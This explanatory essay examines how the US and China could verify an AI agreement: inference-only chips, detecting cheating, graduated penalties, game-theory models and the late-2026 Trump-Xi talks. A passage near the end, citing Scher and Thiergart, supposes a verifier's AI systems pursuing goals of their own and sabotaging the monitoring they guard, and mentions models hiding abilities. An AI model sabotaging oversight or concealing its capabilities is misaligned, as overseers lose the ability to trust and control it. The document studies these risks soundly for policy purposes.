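In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed applying this idea to nearly every new AI chip. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from chips that can train leading models to inference-only chips. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years and that it assumes both the United States and China want it.

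Holliday said an inference-only chip would restrict operations needed for training. This is difficult on a programmable chip, because both training and inference consist largely of multiplying and adding tables of numbers. A chip could instead accept only approved models, but this would depend entirely on the kind of on-chip security that researchers have often broken.

A more robust option is to build one model's weights permanently into the chip. Taalas already makes such chips, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Changing the model requires altering two metal layers at the factory, so customers cannot change it on chips they already own. Analysts call this inflexibility the biggest risk for buyers, since a new model could make the chips obsolete within months. Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday reply in Mint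 that a pause would make the chips more attractive, because there would be fewer new models to replace the old ones.

Even these chips could help with some training, because a state could use them to generate large amounts of synthetic data and then train a new model on that data with a smaller number of old chips. Baker and colleagues warn that generating such data may be a growing part of training. The pause therefore depends on finding the old chips. Fithian argues that a state that cheated would have to hide a very large operation, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He also says that expensive chips leave a long paper trail, partly because American businesses report them to claim tax deductions. His argument is reasonable for chips that American companies bought openly, but less reassuring about smuggled chips in China. If the world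 had ten million training-capable chips, missing even 2 per cent would leave enough for two such runs.

Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 400 after five years. A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers could no longer test their ideas on new leading models. But for the same run still to need 10,000 chips after ten years, efficiency could improve by only about 26 per cent a year, instead of tripling. The Mint article accepts that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

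The people who decide which models get approved, and the developers of those models, are best placed to abuse the pause. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. They also suggest internationally governed research sites where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared work. Those sites would need close supervision because, after a few years, they might hold most of the world's remaining capacity to train a leading model. A host government that seized one would have a large lead in a new AI race.

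Governments would also control the pause through the chip supply chain. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. This gives a few governments considerable power over new chips, and they could use that power to favour their own companies. Fithian thinks these governments could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that stopping it would be much harder than getting it to agree.

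### From an odd reading to a penalty

Most evidence of a violation will be ambiguous. Suppose power meters show the 10,000 chips in the earlier example running almost continuously for 90 days, but at 40 per cent utilisation the declared work accounts for only 19 million of their 21.6 million chip-hours. The missing 2.6 million could have performed 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but three such periods would be enough to train a forbidden model. The chips could also have run at 35 per cent utilisation, in which case the declared work would account for all the chip-hours.

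Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to such a finding. The Verifier would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The state might answer that a software fault slowed the run and offer the maintenance records.

If that did not settle the matter, the Verifier could investigate the suspicious data centre more thoroughly by checking more segments of the training run, interviewing more staff and running the declared job with the same fault on similar machines. If the job also reached 35 per cent there, the explanation would look sound. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear site repeat its whole inventory. The time and expense involved encourage operators to keep good records.

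The next response is to allow checks that the agreement normally rules out. The tests could release a few kilobytes instead of a single pass-or-fail result, though that might be enough to reveal part of an algorithm. More people could read the secret declarations, starting with the state's own relevant employees, and eventually the Verifier's experts could perhaps read the code. An honest state may find these checks worse than a fine, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how much evidence justifies them.

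In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day, and idling a million costs $48 million. The pause would stop a violation in declared data centres but not in hidden ones. If the chips had compliance locks, the Verifier might impose the pause itself, which is another reason to require several signatures.

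Finally, the enforcing parties could apply part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest this to deter a state from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. Suppose each finding like this one brings 30 per cent of the full penalty. A state that needs three three-month periods to train its forbidden model, with a finding in each, would incur 90 per cent in total. An honest state with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period would incur an average of 3 per cent per period. If the chance of a false alarm were 50 per cent, that average would be 15 per cent, and the state would probably leave the agreement.

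These responses also take 84 days in total, nearly as long as the original training run: two weeks for explanations, six for a closer investigation and four for intrusive checks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. The parties might therefore have to run several of these steps at once, or demand a partial pause early on.

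Baker and colleagues do not say what the penalties should be. By analogy with the IAEA's power to withdraw assistance, the first penalty could be losing the benefits of the agreement itself, such as access to chips or to another state's models. The United States already restricts the sale of its best chips to China, so it could threaten to cut off sales only if the agreement had first relaxed those restrictions in return for verification. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and could suspend exports of those.

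Wider sanctions would need other countries to join, and those countries would want to see evidence. If all this failed, the injured state could stop complying with the agreement, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty. Doing so would free the injured state to catch up, but would also release the violator from every remaining limit.

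## Whether rival states would agree to verification and keep to the agreement

Most penalties for breaking an agreement take effect slowly, so they deter a state only if it expects to care about them for years. An AI race may not last that long. A government that expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might think it could then ignore sanctions. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon use game theory to work out when two rivals would hold back even though neither can directly see whether the other is doing so. Unlike Baker and colleagues' working paper, their report went through formal peer review.

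### A game in two stages

In the first stage of the game, each of the two states decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. The oversight could include a register of chips, licences, audits of data centres and a duty to report incidents. The second stage is repeated until AGI arrives, and in each period each state complies, races openly or cheats in secret. A rival can respond to open racing at once, but a state that cheats in secret gains ground while its rival is still holding back.

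The two stages are connected because a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove anything about it to a rival. Suppose the US government has no list of the American companies with clusters of 10,000 chips. It cannot declare those clusters, and it may sign a false declaration without knowing that one of the companies has trained a forbidden model. The Chinese government could not distinguish this from deliberate cheating. Sytsma and Moon conclude that without domestic oversight, rivals cannot credibly commit to restraint even when both want it. They advise governments to treat registers and audits as part of national security.

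Domestic oversight is not enough by itself, because a government could keep accurate records for its own use and show its rival false ones. The rival would still need the hashes, meters and inspections described earlier, but those checks work much better when their results can be compared with records.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts with a game that the United States and China play only once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game matters because each state can then punish the other for cheating in an earlier round.

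### Why the threat weakens near the end

A simple condition illustrates how this price depends on time. It is only an illustration and does not come from the RAND report. Suppose cheating brings a single gain g, the rival detects it with probability p, and a state caught cheating loses L in every later period. After each period, there is a probability d that the race continues for another one. The expected loss is p × (Ld + Ld² + Ld³ + …), so the threat deters cheating if

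g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)

The last term, d/(1 − d), is the average number of periods still to come. With g = 10 and L = 2, the expected loss changes as follows.

| Chance that the race continues, d | Average periods to come | Expected loss if p = 0.5 | Expected loss if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If each period lasts three months, 19 periods are nearly five years and 4 periods are one year. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the same penalty deters cheating when AGI seems five years away but not when it seems one year away. At one year, even certain detection would not be enough, because the expected loss of 8 is less than the gain of 10. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty per period would have to rise from 2 to 5 to deter cheating.

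Slow procedures make this worse. The responses described earlier for an ambiguous finding take 84 days, or nearly one period. If the penalty starts one period later, the expected loss at d = 0.8 falls from 4 to 3.2.

Whether states keep to the agreement depends on how close their leaders believe AGI is. If one government expects it in a year and the other in ten, only the first may be tempted to cheat, and the second may not notice that threats no longer deter the first.

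Sytsma and Moon find the same loss of deterrence in their model. They think that once AGI seems imminent, the only penalties that may still deter cheating are those that affect a state's position after AGI arrives. They advise states to develop such penalties early, while ordinary punishment can still reinforce them. For example, the parties could agree that whoever builds AGI will share its benefits only with governments that kept to the agreement. That might deter a state that fears it could cheat and still lose the race, but it would do little to deter one confident of winning, because the winner would already have the benefits and might be too powerful to punish.

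### Fear of catastrophe, and doubt about the other side

A state has less reason to cheat if cheating might cause a catastrophe that would harm it too. In the illustration, suppose that secretly rushing ahead adds a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 300 for the cheating state. This reduces the expected gain from cheating from 10 to 4, so the threat is just enough to deter it even at d = 0.8. If the state's leaders believe the added chance is only 0.5 per cent, the expected gain is 8.5 and the threat does not deter them.

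Fear of catastrophe deters only leaders who believe in the danger and think their own project would add to it. Sytsma and Moon find that it does not deter a state that cheats purely to get AGI first, so detection is still necessary. Fear could also make a race more likely if each government thinks it is more careful than its rival and so wants to finish first.

Doubt about whether a rival will take part can prevent an agreement from starting. Suppose a state loses 4 units of benefit by making its AI industry visible, and gains 10 from mutual restraint, which is possible only if both states make their industries visible. The state gains on average only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If it loses 7 units instead of 4, the chance must be more than 70 per cent. Two states that both prefer restraint may therefore each decide not to build any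 oversight, because neither is sure enough that the other will.

In the RAND model, whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. Sytsma and Moon therefore suggest that a state consider helping its rival to build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring systems. Such help would be hard to defend in Congress, but it has a partial precedent in the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet nuclear weapons. Russia was then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, whereas China would be a full competitor.

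Nobody can measure the gain from secretly reaching AGI first, so the model cannot predict whether an agreement would last. It does show what a government would have to change to make one more durable. Better monitoring makes violations more likely to be detected and quicker procedures bring penalties sooner, but neither helps much if leaders believe that someone will soon reach AGI and that whoever gets there first will take everything.

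### When enough monitoring is too much

The RAND report recommends methods that protect secrets because revealing them adds to the disadvantages of transparency. Coe and Vaynman consider these disadvantages the main reason arms control is so rare. They ask why states have seldom negotiated limits on their weapons. Two states that build up equally may end up with the same balance as before but much poorer, when they could have agreed to keep that balance and saved the money.

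Their explanation is the transparency-security trade-off. If m is the amount that the monitoring reveals, the Verifier needs at least a certain amount, and the Prover can tolerate at most another:

needed for assurance ≤ m ≤ tolerable for security

If detecting cheating requires more monitoring than a state can allow without endangering its security, no level of monitoring satisfies both states, and the agreement fails even if each would have kept to it. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

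AI chips are one case where the two amounts can conflict. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A register of every chip leaving Chinese factories would give the United States a production figure in place of his estimate. It might also reveal where smuggled American chips end up, which would help Washington close gaps in its export controls. Because the United States is trying to limit China's chip supply, the register could do China considerable harm even without revealing what any chip computes.

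*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that new sensors and automated analysis can make it easier both to check compliance and to spy. Better technology leaves less room for an agreement if the amount of monitoring a Prover can tolerate falls faster than the amount a Verifier needs.

### Three inspections or seven

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this reasoning to AI in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). His test case is similar to the example agreement used here, except that the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would warn each side of what the other is doing without limiting what either may build. Daley chose it because he thinks states are more likely to accept an agreement of this kind.

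Daley's central claim is that attempts to solve one problem with monitoring AI can make another worse:

1. A state fears espionage, so it restricts what the monitors may see.
2. With less information, the other state is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

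AI can speed up each step of working out a state's secrets from the data it shares for verification. A program that can spot a forbidden training run may also be able to infer secrets from data that looks harmless. The timing of a laboratory's compliance reports might show how often it runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The Prover, the state demonstrating its compliance, must also consider what its rival could learn from the same data in ten years with better AI.

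Daley's historical example is the negotiation of a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that some inspections were necessary. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which both countries continued until around 1990.

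The choice between three inspections and seven was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. No scientist had calculated that three were too few or that seven were enough. Opponents of a complete ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it was unclear how easily a state could do this without leaving other evidence. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state, while supporters stressed the difficulties it would face.

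Governments would face a similar argument over AI. In the earlier example, raising the chance of catching a falsified training record from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 460 checks instead of 300. The sampling formula shows how many checks each standard requires, but not which standard the US Senate or the Chinese leadership should accept, so an opponent could keep asking for a slightly higher one.

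### Can confidential checks break the cycle?

Daley's cycle depends on assurance and exposure rising together, which confidentiality-preserving methods are meant to prevent. If a neutral data centre runs 460 checks instead of 300 and still releases only a pass or a fail, the Verifier gains assurance without learning more about the model. A zero-knowledge proof could do the same without a neutral data centre. States would still argue over standards, but a state could meet a higher standard with some extra computation and without revealing more secrets.

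Daley accepts part of this. He says a well-designed zero-knowledge proof can limit what its records reveal, under stated assumptions. He also proposes "filterability", which requires that the monitoring system separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could do this against a hostile state.

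Confidential checks seem to protect a state's secrets well when they cover declared computations. The timing of reports could reveal when chips were busy, but this looks manageable, since a data centre could report on a fixed schedule regardless of use. The checks offer much less protection when inspectors are looking for undeclared activity, because inspectors have to enter and search buildings, and they cannot reduce everything they see to a pass or a fail. Better checks on declared work might even make these searches more important, because a state that could no longer cheat in its declared work would have to cheat at hidden sites.

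Joint tests of verification methods might help if they took place before governments became attached to particular numbers. Daley suggests that agencies, chipmakers and independent scientists find out what each method detects, how much sensitive information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. They would agree on the types of cheating to consider, disclose who paid for the tests and have others repeat them. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection each time agreement seemed close.

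This also has nuclear precedents. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check nuclear tests and so made progress towards arms control. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades working on methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. As Daley says, an AI counterpart would have to work faster.

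Daley also assumes, without trying to prove it, that both sides want some warning. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning, and no experiment can remove this limit of his proposal.

### If the cheat has very capable AI

Governments might agree to strict limits only after AI systems have become about as capable as human experts. Scher and Thiergart worry that most verification methods would fail by then, because their designers had today's threats in mind.

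Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with a 2024 study of data-centre security by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The strongest attacker in that study is roughly equivalent to 1,000 people working for years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few organisations can mount such an attack now. Scher and Thiergart suggest that with AI systems as good as experts, many more might be able to, and a state's most important operations might involve the equivalent of 100,000 experts.

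Programmers can update software quickly, but if AI finds a flaw in a chip's security circuits, the parties may have to replace millions of chips while a cheating party is already using the flaw. Cryptography might also fail. A state that learned how to make two files with the same hash could prepare a false training record along with the true one, and show the Verifier whichever suited it. Superintelligent AI might find ways to make advanced chips without the factories that inspectors watch.

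The Verifier could also use AI, both to look for flaws before the chips went into service and to draw out abilities that a Prover's model was hiding. But a Prover that wanted to cheat would need to find only one flaw the Verifier had missed. The Verifier's AI systems might also have goals of their own and sabotage the monitoring they are supposed to protect. Scher and Thiergart conclude that it is probably futile to try to design methods now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

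This worry applies less to an agreement that stops AI from reaching that level than to one that only provides warning. An agreement that limits AI capabilities also limits the tools available for breaking it. Under the agreement Daley describes, both states keep building better AI, so the monitoring has to keep improving too. Baker and colleagues' aim of monitoring the most advanced models has the same weakness. States may find an agreement that only provides warning easier to accept, but it could be harder to keep verifiable.

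### The argument in the United States

David Sacks, the investor whom Trump chose in 2024 as his White House AI adviser, claims that the United States cannot verify China's compliance with an agreement on AI. That is true today, because no working system exists and tens of thousands of chips could be missing from any register. The research does not support the stronger claim that verification is impossible. Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify rules on data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort, but the United States will remain unable to verify compliance if governments treat the current lack of a system as a reason not to build one.

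Some Americans see no need for an agreement because the United States is ahead. Bessent told CNBC that American frontier laboratories are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Scher and Thiergart, who favour preparing for an agreement, accept that the United States might manage without one for a time if it had strong export controls and very good protection against the theft of model weights. It could then control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation alone.

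In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools. Amodo argues that the tools would let the two countries slow down without having to trust each other.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, returned to the subject in September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Outside evaluators could contribute to the domestic oversight that Sytsma and Moon consider necessary, although Beijing would learn little about the rest of the American industry from a voluntary arrangement with one company.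 A critic could also point out that a slower race benefits companies that are already ahead.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that controlling AI safely requires time more than chips, energy or money, and urged Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on the subject. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. Each country could start its own safety measures without having to verify the other's. If these measures included registers and audits, they would also produce the records a later agreement would need.

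### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

Chinese officials have been more willing to call for international cooperation on AI. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He also promised to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. This general support for cooperation does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

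Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI remained promising. Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they said before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls, and thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They would probably see a proposal to count China's chips as another control.

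Some discussion in China has become more specific. In a 2026 Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri suggests that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could give the two sides something definite to check, for example whether a company ran an agreed test.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to bring the two research communities together. Twelve researchers from China and Western countries published it through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

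Shih and colleagues say that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Their paper shows that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on how to approach the problem, but it does not commit either government, and researchers who want cooperation are the most likely to write such a paper.

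### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their May meeting in Beijing, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) noted that Washington had not yet issued a matching statement.

At their second meeting, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the AI dialogue that month, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News.

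On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said both sides should also be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their models. But public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

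Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

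No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but it mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bessent's version covers many more military operations.

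Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He later said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and called the technology "almost completely good". Timothy Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times that Trump also said "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

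If the RAND model is broadly right, these remarks are a poor sign for an agreement. A leader who thinks the winner takes everything sees a large gain from cheating, and one who thinks AI is almost completely good has little fear of causing a catastrophe. But leaders do not always negotiate the way they speak in public, and Trump has also said that the United States must be careful with AI.

None of the understandings reached by early December provides for verification. The incident channel relies on a government to report its own problems. This could help after an accident, when both sides want to prevent a misunderstanding, but a state secretly breaking an agreement would not send a warning. Exchanging testing methods could prepare for verification if engineers from both countries learned to trust the same tests, but it would not let either country test the other's models.

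The understanding on military AI would be especially hard to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said which operations count as major, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. Even with clear definitions, counting chips and measuring their electricity use would not show whether a human made the decision. An approval log might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had time to consider the target. A threshold on training would be much easier to verify, but by early December neither government had publicly proposed one to the other.

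The United States and China had scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, but neither appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still had to settle the future of their tariff truce.
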